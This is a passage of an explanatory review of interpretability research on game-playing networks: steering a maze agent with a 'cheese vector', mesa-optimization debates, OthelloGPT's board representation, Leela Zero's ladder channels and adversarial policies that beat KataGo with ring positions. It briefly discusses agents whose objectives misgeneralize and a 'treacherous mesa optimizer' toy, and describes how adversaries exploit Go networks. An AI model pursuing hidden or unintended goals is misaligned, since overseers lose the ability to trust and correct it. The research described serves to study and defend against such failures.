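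To find where the network represents the cheese's location, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that maps onto the maze. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found ten more such channels by eye.

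They tested these 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when both mazes have cheese in the same place. In 200 mazes, it changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the locations matched and in 40% when they didn't. So the channels mostly carry the location of the cheese, plus a little other information. The effect looked weaker when averaged over every square in the maze. By that measure, swaps changed the action probabilities by 1.26% for a different location and 0.88% for the same one, and Turner thought the hypothesis should produce a larger difference.

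The "cheese vector" came from an even simpler idea. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times, and subtracted:

$$v = A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{no cheese}}$$

Here $A$ stands for all 32,768 activations at the halfway layer. They then subtracted $v$ from the activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. At the starting square, this just restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The activations are different everywhere else, so the same subtraction wasn't guaranteed to do anything sensible there.

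Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size only made its movements incoherent.

The team first guessed that they had found a general motivation to seek cheese that they could strengthen or weaken. But adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in the same place or within a couple of squares. Peli Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one spot from the network. That would also explain why adding the vector does so little, since the network can already detect the cheese. In some mazes, but not others, the altered network behaved almost exactly as if there were no cheese. By contrast, adding a vector for the top right corner drew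 the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Turner and others later used the same kind of subtraction to steer language models.

Retargeting was more ambitious. The researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability $p_i$ of each correct move on the $n$-step path to the chosen square and calculated

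$$\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score per step was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These per-step scores overstate how well the edits control the mouse. On a ten-step path that scores 0.647, the mouse has only about a 1% chance of reaching its target without a wrong move.

The further a target lay from the route to the top right, the less often the mouse went there. Sometimes the mouse ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team had not found.

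These experiments found a representation of a place the mouse might go, but not of a route to that place or of several routes that the network compares. Mini and colleagues did not determine whether the later layers use the cheese's location to plan or feed it into rules such as "turn toward cheese that is close by".

### Mazes as text

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023) set out a plan to look for search directly. Michael Ivanitskiy led the team, which met through AI Safety Camp, as Langosco's team had. They planned to train small transformers to find the shortest path through a maze, then look inside them for signs of search, such as parallel exploration of several paths. They also planned to probe for squares further along the path. They expected a network that searches to cope better with unfamiliar mazes than one that relies on heuristics.

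These transformers receive each maze as a randomly ordered list of which squares connect, followed by the start and the target, rather than as a picture. They then output the path one square at a time. Each square has its own symbol, but the symbols don't show which squares are neighbours. Nothing prevents the network from outputting an impossible path.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), the best network got the path exactly right in 82% of new six-by-six mazes. It reached the target in 99%, often by jumping through a wall. In seven-by-seven mazes, it still reached the target 98% of the time, but only 29% of its paths were exactly right. It had learned to end at the target much more reliably than to stay within the walls. It was weakest on the first move, which depends on the direction of the target. In the six-by-six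 mazes, it got 87% of first moves right, compared with 98% of moves at random points on the path.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict every wall in the maze from the activations at one position, a marker just before the path begins. By the second layer, the probes could reconstruct most of the maze. The walls became easier to read at about the same point in training as the network's performance improved. But this is only a correlation, and some other networks solved mazes well without a map the probes could read. In a smaller network trained on mazes without forks, the team also found an attention head, a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. This head focused on squares one step away, which would help the network follow a corridor but not choose between two corridors.

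Attempts to change the network's behaviour through such probes had little success. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand what the features should represent.

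The study examined two networks of about 19 million parameters, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Attention heads in the first layer gathered information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it in the text. Terry then represented each connection with one feature, while Stan used a general semicolon feature along with one specific to the connection. Stan's use of two features may explain why editing along a single probe direction had failed.

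Spies and colleagues switched these features on and off and checked whether the path changed to match. Switching on a missing connection could send the network through a wall as if there were a gap. This worked in 35% of cases for Stan. Switching connections on generally worked better than switching them off, but the comparison is only meaningful for Terry, because testing a removal meant starting with a maze that had one extra connection, and Stan already failed on lists of connections that long. Oddly, Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers switched on inside it, even though it would have failed with the same connection in its input.

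These networks build a map of the maze and use it. Spies and colleagues call the map a causal world model, meaning a representation that preserves the structure of the environment and affects what the network does. Any search would have to happen in the later layers, and they did not trace how those layers turn the map into a path.

### Where this leaves mesa-optimizers

Hubinger got the demonstration he wanted of an agent whose skill carries over to new mazes but whose objective does not, though it didn't settle his disagreement with Shah. Shah would have been right if a network with no internal search had gone skilfully to the wrong place, but nobody has established that the mouse or the other agents lack search. The mouse's sensitivity to straight-line distance and the mismatch in CoinRun make it less likely that one clean objective controls everything these agents do, but both are compatible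 with some search among the heuristics.

Some of the disagreement is about how to define mesa-optimization. Langosco's paper says it does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, but one of his co-authors later commented that this depends on the definition, and that an agent that reliably solves mazes can reasonably be called an optimizer even if it does no explicit search. The comment was on *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer*, a forum post about a toy agent whose programmer built in a forward simulation by hand. The co-author's usage would make nearly every network in this section a mesa-optimizer, but it abandons the 2019 definition, which was based on what a network computes internally.

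The kind of maze these researchers mostly used is also a poor place to look for search. The mouse's mazes and those for Stan and Terry have no loops, so only one route without backtracking connects any two squares. A network can find that route with the rule from the first section, repeatedly blocking off dead ends, and never has to compare two plans that both work. The transformer team knew of a recurrent network that seemed to solve mazes this way. After the mouse study, one commenter suggested a harder test, in which a maze has two long branches that both end at the top right and the cheese is swapped from one to the other. Rules about distance and direction would help little there, because both branches end in the same area.

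A positive result might not have carried over to larger systems anyway. *clarifying mesa optimization*, another forum post, predicts that real mesa-optimizers will mostly be complicated stacks of heuristics with pieces of different search procedures mixed in. If so, a tidy search algorithm in a maze network would be of limited help in recognizing them. Researchers had not found such an algorithm in the maze transformers, and in 2024 the proposal for a follow-up project, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, still left open whether internal search and goal representations "exist at all".

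## Othello: a network that keeps track of a board it never sees

The maze transformers received a list of the maze's connections before they had to find a path. OthelloGPT, a transformer of similar size, receives only the moves so far in a game of Othello and predicts the next one. Nothing in the input shows that there is a board, that squares have neighbours or that discs have colours.

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so a list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not each disc's current colour.

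In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of the network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides picked legal moves at random. Most later work uses the second version. Random players have no strategy to imitate, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. To make that prediction, a network has to compute which moves are legal now, but computing what would happen afterwards doesn't help. OthelloGPT therefore tests for a world model, meaning a representation of the present state, and not for planning.

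It became central to the debate anyway, because of an argument about language models. Some critics held that a network trained to predict sequences learns only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, and nothing about the process that produces the sequences. In Othello, researchers know exactly what that process is. An earlier group had trained a language model on chess moves and found that it behaved as if it tracked the board, but had not examined its internal workings. Philosophers have also taken up the example. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats OthelloGPT as a system that learns a hidden model of a game from its moves alone. The result also matters for planning, since a network can hardly work out what a move would change without some representation of the position.

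The version trained on random games chooses an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network and 5% for the championship version. To check that it had not memorized games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with a disc on C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and editing it

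Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than their roughly 27% error on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe still got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so the low error was not simply a result of the probes computing the board themselves.

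The team then tested whether the network uses this information. They took a game in progress, picked one square, and adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe read a new board $B'$ on which that square had changed colour:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of each adjustment. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from the starting one onward, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original disc using information the edit had not changed.

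The researchers took the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Without the edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors because it was still predicting moves for the old board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards are the most persuasive part of the study, because the network cannot have memorized moves for a board that never occurs.

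The same edits show which squares a prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, these are almost exactly the squares that make the predicted move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also matter, which fits the way experts choose moves. This is about the closest the work comes to studying strategy, and it shows that predictions depend on the whole position, not that they depend on future moves.

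### Mine and yours

The need for a nonlinear probe left some doubt about how much of the board state the probe was computing itself rather than reading from the network. Neel Nanda removed most of that doubt in a personal project, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, using the network and code that Li had released. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then set out the full result. Both projects classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white.

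For example, Black starts a game of Othello with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and flips it. It is then White's turn.

| Square | Colour before | Colour after | Before, Black to move | After, White to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 (new disc) | empty | black | empty | yours |
| D5 (flipped) | white | black | yours | yours |
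| D4 | black | black | mine | yours |
| E5 | black | black | mine | yours |
| E4 | white | white | yours | mine |

The colour coding changes the label of the flipped disc and no other old disc, while the relative coding changes the label of every old disc except the flipped one. The flipped disc, on D5, was "yours" when Black was about to move and is still "yours" now that White is. The relative coding suits the rules of the game. White can now play C4, C6 or E6, and in each case a "yours" disc lies between the empty square and the "mine" disc on E4. The same description covers Black's legal moves on Black's turn, so the network needs one set of rules instead of two.

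It also explains why linear probes failed to find the colours. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product in all four cases. A probe with an extra layer can compute the product.

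With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on a network where linear colour probes stayed at about 75%. Editing also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one direction to the activations at each layer. This cut the average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and brought the errors down to 0.02. They warned against projecting preconceptions onto a network. Black and white had seemed the obvious labels to look for, and the first linear probes did poorly because of that choice.

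### How much of the board the moves give away

It's still hard to say whether a score of 75% is good, bad or meaningless. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them headroom, and scores a probe by how much of it the probe recovers:

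$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used a predictor that is given who placed each disc and how long ago, but doesn't compute flips. In the example above, its input would still show D5 as white. It gets 80% of squares right, compared with 46% for always giving the most common answer.

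The linear black/white probe is 74% accurate, which is below the floor for its labels. It scores −0.30 on the formula, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/yours probe is 99% accurate, against a floor of 81% for its labels. That closes 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, so the network represents the effect of flips linearly.

Garg's nonlinear colour probe recovered only 45%, but that figure probably understates what is there. It was 89% accurate, well short of what Li and colleagues had achieved, and Garg notes that these probes had fewer training examples. Putting the original 98.3% into the same formula gives roughly 91%. The choice of floor matters as well. If the simple predictor has only the move number and the position of the square, the floor drops to 62%, and even the linear colour probe appears to recover a third of the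 headroom. (Garg also applied the method to well-known probes of language models, some of which did much worse.)

### A bag of heuristics

None of this shows how the network computes the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by Jennifer Lin and three colleagues, is the most direct attempt to explain it. Their best guess was that the network updates the board using many independent rules, each about a small part of it, rather than a single procedure. They could not rule out that it also has a compact algorithm. Many of these rules determine who owns a disc, so "heuristic" here means more than a rule for choosing actions.

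They traced one such rule to the first two layers. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the rule shifts the estimates for B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". This is usually right, because a disc placed next to a line of occupied squares has often just captured that line, and captured discs belong to the player who moved. But the move may have been legal because of some other line, in which case B4 or C4 can still belong to the player whose turn it now is. The rule applies anyway, and later layers correct the mistake. In the activations, the estimate for a square often moves back and forth from layer to layer before it settles, as one would expect if the network were adding together many fallible rules.

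Further on, the network works out the legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as an empty G1 followed by two opposing discs and one of the player's own. Lin's team found 610 neurons that each respond almost perfectly to a small group of patterns for the same move. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which is useful because a corner move, for example, can't be legal in the first few turns.

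The causal evidence for individual pattern neurons was weaker. Switching off one of them in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, switching them off raised the probability by 15 points. The team thinks those neurons lower the probability of moves that would otherwise get more than their equal share.

Singh and colleagues automated the search a year later. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5, counting from zero), trees of at most four questions predicted the activity of 913 out of 2,048 neurons well. When the well-predicted neurons were replaced with their trees, layer by layer, the network's accuracy stayed high, whereas deleting those neurons reduced it sharply.

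A finer test was less conclusive. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, then compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases the move keeps much of its probability through some other mechanism. The paper also cites separate work by Maar (2025) on circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and are not local rules.

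Nanda and colleagues had already noticed signs of a second way to find legal moves. From about halfway through the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board does, and this becomes more common toward the end. A cruder rule may be enough when few empty squares are left and most of them are legal. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

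### Testing the model from outside

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a network keeps track of the board, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows with an invented game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until every column is full. A program that always gives the seven columns equal probability has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. The program errs only once a column fills up, which may be hundreds of moves away.

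They therefore test longer continuations. If two openings lead to the same board, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should identify continuations that are legal on one but not the other. The network trained on championship games did badly on both tests, and the network trained on random games did well on both. When the researchers replaced some moves with other legal ones, the championship network failed immediately, while the other still produced near-perfect games.

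This paper is evidence that the OthelloGPT most researchers study has a world model, although people often cite it as evidence against world models in general. It undermines the idea that good probe scores and legal moves are enough to establish a world model, because the championship network had looked fairly similar to that OthelloGPT on those older tests.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks learn more about the structure of a game from random games than from real play, but their comparison can't quite establish this because the random set was also nearly 180 times larger. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) measured the effect of size in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on different amounts of Othello data. The models chose illegal moves about 8% to 17% of the time after training on two million random games,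 and all of them did so less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full 20 million. Prior training on ordinary language often made the models worse.

Yuan and Søgaard argue that their results are much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. They found that a linear mapping could bring the last-layer activations of different models into close agreement, which suggests that the models learn the same thing. But all the models were learning to predict the same legal moves, so the agreement could partly reflect those predictions rather than a shared representation of the board. The edited boards remain better evidence of what OthelloGPT represents. To test longer-term planning, Yuan and Søgaard also asked for two moves at a time, and error rates rose to between 3% and 6% even with all the data. Producing two legal moves in a row requires a model to keep the board up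 to date, but it doesn't require choosing a move for what it leads to.

The strongest challenge to the network trained on random games is that it tends to treat different boards as too similar when they allow the same moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how models extrapolate from a small amount of information, on the theory that this reveals which differences they treat as important. On Othello, they tend to extrapolate according to the set of legal next moves.

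Many squares have no effect on which moves are currently legal, so predicting the next move doesn't directly train the network to represent them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers two explanations for why the network represents them anyway. Later predictions can use information stored at the present move, so training also rewards storing what will be needed later. The network also uses the same weights at every move, so the computation that tracks a square when it matters also runs when it doesn't.

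They repeated a training run and split each update to the weights according to these sources. For squares that matter now, all the pressure together was clearly stronger, and the direct part clearly contributed. For the other squares, the direct part had no detectable effect, while both indirect parts still pushed the network toward representing them. As this predicts, probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately. The board is really there, but it is sharpest where the next prediction depends on it. (Storing something for later use is not planning either, since it involves no representation of a particular future move.)

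### Other rules and broken rules

If a network's representation of the board were only a by-product of one game's statistics, a network that learned two games might use unrelated rules of thumb for each. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move that traps a long line of discs flips only the two at the ends of the line. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs.

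The networks mostly used one representation of the board for both games. Chawla and colleagues could edit the board in one game with probe directions from the other, and this changed the predicted moves almost as well as using the game's own directions. A third variant kept the same rules but scrambled the symbols for the squares. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gave 0.68.

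Sometimes the same list of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards. The best prediction is then a mixture of the two sets of legal moves, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues found a place in the middle layers that represents which game is being played, and by steering it they could change which rules the network applied. This goes a little beyond tracking a board. However, they deliberately use the weaker definition of a world model, which requires only a representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, not a model that can run the game forward.

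*From States to Dynamics* separates illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap no opposing discs, and those that would have been legal for the other player. The move the network ranks highest is almost always legal, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network also makes more mistakes after a pass. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the input does not mark passes, so the network can't just count moves to tell whose turn it is. Garg found that its highest-ranked move was illegal 1.3% of the time after a pass, compared with 0.06% overall.

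Linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of violation apart. The study also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples and only measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% after a sparse autoencoder had processed the activations. The study did not intervene on this difference, so it is unknown whether the network uses it.

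### A board assembled from local rules

OthelloGPT can't compute the board by starting from the opening position and applying each move's flips in turn, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move. A transformer's layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous moves, so a finished board becomes available too late to help build the next one. A reader of the heuristics report made this point in the discussion below it. To decide which discs flip, the network needs to know who owns them, which depends on earlier flips, so it has to work from partly finished guesses. Rules that are usually right, followed by other rules that correct them, may be close to the best it can do.

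The board and the rules are therefore compatible accounts of the network. The middle layers represent the board, and the editing experiments show that later layers rely on it. The rules describe how the network works out the board and then finds legal moves. The two accounts would conflict if the rules went straight from the moves played to a prediction, without using the board. Something like that may happen in some late positions, but as a general account it can't explain why changing one disc in the activations changes the predictions to match.

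People can still disagree about whether so many rules deserve to be called an algorithm. Another reader of the report pointed out that a circuit for adding numbers in parallel also looks like a mass of unrelated small checks, as does an ordinary program for finding legal moves if you watch the processor run it. These are algorithms because a short description generates all the checks. All 1,036 patterns in Othello follow from one sentence about trapping discs in a line, but nobody has found that sentence represented in the network, which seems to have learned the patterns square by square. It could therefore fail in odd ways in rare positions that a ten-line program would handle correctly.

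A planner would also need to work out which discs a move would flip before anyone plays it, and then judge the resulting board. Training on random games does very little to teach OthelloGPT to do this.

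## Go: how a strong network reads ladders and where it fails

Unlike OthelloGPT, most strong Go networks are trained to predict the result of a search, so their training favors evaluating what a move leads to.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

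### A chase across the board

A ladder begins when the attacker reduces one of the defender's stones to one liberty. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The exchange repeats, with each of the defender's extensions at a right angle to the last, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of liberties and loses the whole group. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

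A breaker can be 30 moves or more from the start of the chase and still determine whether the first move is good. To judge the ladder in a single pass, a network has to bring information about that distant stone to the point where the chase begins. It could do this by playing out the chase internally, which would be look-ahead along one line, since nearly every move is forced. It could also get the right answer by checking whether the defender has a stone on the diagonal.

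Most strong Go networks follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that taught itself the game. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. A separate program uses both to search through lines of play, and the moves it explores most get the highest values in an improved set of probabilities, $\pi$. Apart from a penalty on large weights, training adjusts the network to minimize

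$$(z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, +1 or −1. The second term is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, so the network learns to guess in one pass what the search would conclude. It becomes quite good at this. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave the network alone a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 rated 3,144, and that version did use search.

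Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported in *ELF OpenGo* that Facebook's open version of the program never fully mastered ladders, although an earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. After testing 100 ladder positions, Facebook AI (2019) thought it likely that the network learns ladders one length at a time rather than as a general pattern. The search doesn't fully compensate, because it favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability. If the network gives each forced move a 90% probability, the whole 30-move sequence gets only about 4%.

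### What probes find in Go networks

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) tested whether networks represent the concepts that Go players talk about. Using 9,524 games with comments by volunteer reviewers, they trained linear probes to predict which of 30 common Go terms a comment would contain from a network's activations. They probed two networks, one trained to imitate human games and the other from ELF OpenGo.

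On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, "pincer" (an attack near a corner) scored 0.91 for both networks, while "atari" (a threat to capture) scored about 0.7. Ordinary words were generally harder to predict, though "opponents" reached 0.89 in one network. The comments are a noisy guide because reviewers often don't mention what both players can already see. Patterns that a program could detect by rule, such as four stones in a row, scored 0.96 and 0.98 on average. Tomlin and colleagues did not test whether either network uses these concepts to choose moves.

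Probing a network for the outcome of a ladder comes closer to testing look-ahead. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1.6 million ladders from human games. They added an output to an already trained network and trained it to predict whether the defender escapes. It was right 59% of the time on a convolutional network and 80% on one that also had transformer blocks, which connect distant points directly. Half the ladders ended in escape, so always predicting escape would have been right 50% of the time. The 59% may understate what the convolutional network represents, because the researchers counted every uncertain prediction as wrong. Both networks had learned from human games, not from search.

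### Inside Leela Zero

In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked for the parts of Leela Zero's network that determine how it evaluates ladders. Leela Zero is the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero descends. KataGo was stronger, but its programmers had given it a separate routine that calculates ladders and passes the result to the network. Leela Zero's network receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. It has 47 million parameters in 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

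The network's final stage turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. Du also applied that stage to the activations of earlier layers, which would produce nonsense if each layer stored information in its own format. The shape of the board was recognizable from the first layer. By layer 10, the highest values were roughly on the moves the network eventually preferred, though the full set of probabilities wasn't close to the final one until after layer 30. Many channels therefore keep their meaning from layer to layer. Channel 166 resembles the final move probabilities throughout, and others keep a copy of each player's stones.

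Passing has no point on the board, and the network stores information about it along the top edge. But the weights also gave the third row from the bottom a small influence on passing, so Du predicted that a position with good moves in that row would make the network more likely to pass, and built one to check. Rotating the position makes no difference in Go, but the network gave passing two to three times as much probability in the predicted orientation as in the others.

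For ladders, Du made 50 pairs of boards, one with a breaker and one without. The move that continues the ladder had an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then used activation patching, copying from the board with the breaker to the one without, and measured how much of the difference this reproduced:

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{no breaker}}}{L_{\text{breaker}} - L_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

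Here $L$ is the logarithm of the move's probability. Copying just channel 118 in the first five layers reproduced 79.9% of the difference. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7%. Du had changed 1,805 of about 3.7 million numbers.

Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer. In Du's example, the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and channel 118 responds to the breaker almost as soon as that is possible. A ladder takes four moves, two by each side, to advance one point diagonally, so a breaker seven or eight points away is about 30 moves ahead. Five layers leave little room to work through those moves in order, so the network probably doesn't play out the chase.

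Channel 118 also doesn't depend on a ladder being present. When Du moved one stone to remove the ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked nearly the same. It seems to encode that there is a stone in a certain direction, which later layers seem to use when there is a ladder to judge. This is close to the simple method of checking the diagonal. Du did not find a representation of the later moves themselves, which researchers looked for in chess.

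Much of the computation remains unexplained. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help produce the signal in channel 118, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the ladder effect. Du also didn't explain how the network first recognizes a ladder. The main results cover one of the four diagonal directions. They also cover only two starting lengths, because the network did much worse on shorter and longer ladders. Long ladders are rare in real games, since players who can see the outcome don't play them out. Two other researchers found what appear to be similar early channels for the other directions.

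### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, but a simple added rule prevented this. The second version lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

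The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's method by studying its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

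Other Go programs share KataGo's misjudgement of ring positions, but this particular attack carries over to them much less well. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, which it had never played in training, though even that is a lot for a player that loses to weak amateurs. Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero with the same method, and KataGo's creator, David Wu, found that Leela Zero and two other programs all misjudged ring positions badly.

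Wu suspected that the networks miscount liberties. In a convolutional network, each point exchanges information only with its neighbours, so a natural way to count is to pass running totals along the group. Stone $i$ would pass to its neighbour $j$ the total

$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of empty points beside stone $i$, and $k$ runs over its other neighbours in the group. This works roughly as intended for a line of stones or a branching group. In a ring, the totals come back round and the same liberties count again. Avoiding this would take a more complicated method, and Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of games.

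When Wu broke a ring at one point but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly the right explanation, though he had no evidence from inside the network. He later suggested studying eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, so a network that counted part of an eye twice might treat a ring as impossible to capture.

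Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring with those on a board that differed by one stone. They found a strong difference in a few channels of layer 26 but no comparable difference in earlier layers. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. This comparison suggests where to look for the miscount, but it doesn't show how it happens.

### Attempts at defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Each did well against earlier attacks, but a newly trained adversary could still beat it.

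| Defence | Games lost to earlier attacks | Games lost to a new attack (65,536 positions searched per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent | 42% |
| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | 2.5% (512 positions per move) | 78% |

The new attacks in the table all use rings, and the differences between them hardly matter to a human player. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine-round defence when that network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the network searched 4,096.

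The transformer's losses are evidence against part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer can connect distant points directly, though it might still count liberties twice for some other reason. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes. Ju and colleagues had more success with their mixed network, which lost 24% of games that started from ring positions, compared with 70% for the convolutional network. But they tested it against the existing adversary, and the table shows that such results are a poor guide to how a network will do against a new one.

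### Counting or planning

Correct and faulty methods of counting liberties give the same answer in almost every position that comes up in play, so nobody could tell from KataGo's strength which one it had learned. The mazes with red doors have the same problem, but with two possible goals instead of two procedures. In Scientific American, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Superhuman play is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a general algorithm, whether for counting liberties or for planning.

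One reply is that the ring exposes a weakness in counting or perception rather than in planning. KataGo's losses support this reply. Its search program certainly plans, because people wrote it to, but KataGo still lost because the search relies on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches, and those evaluations can be wrong when there is a ring.

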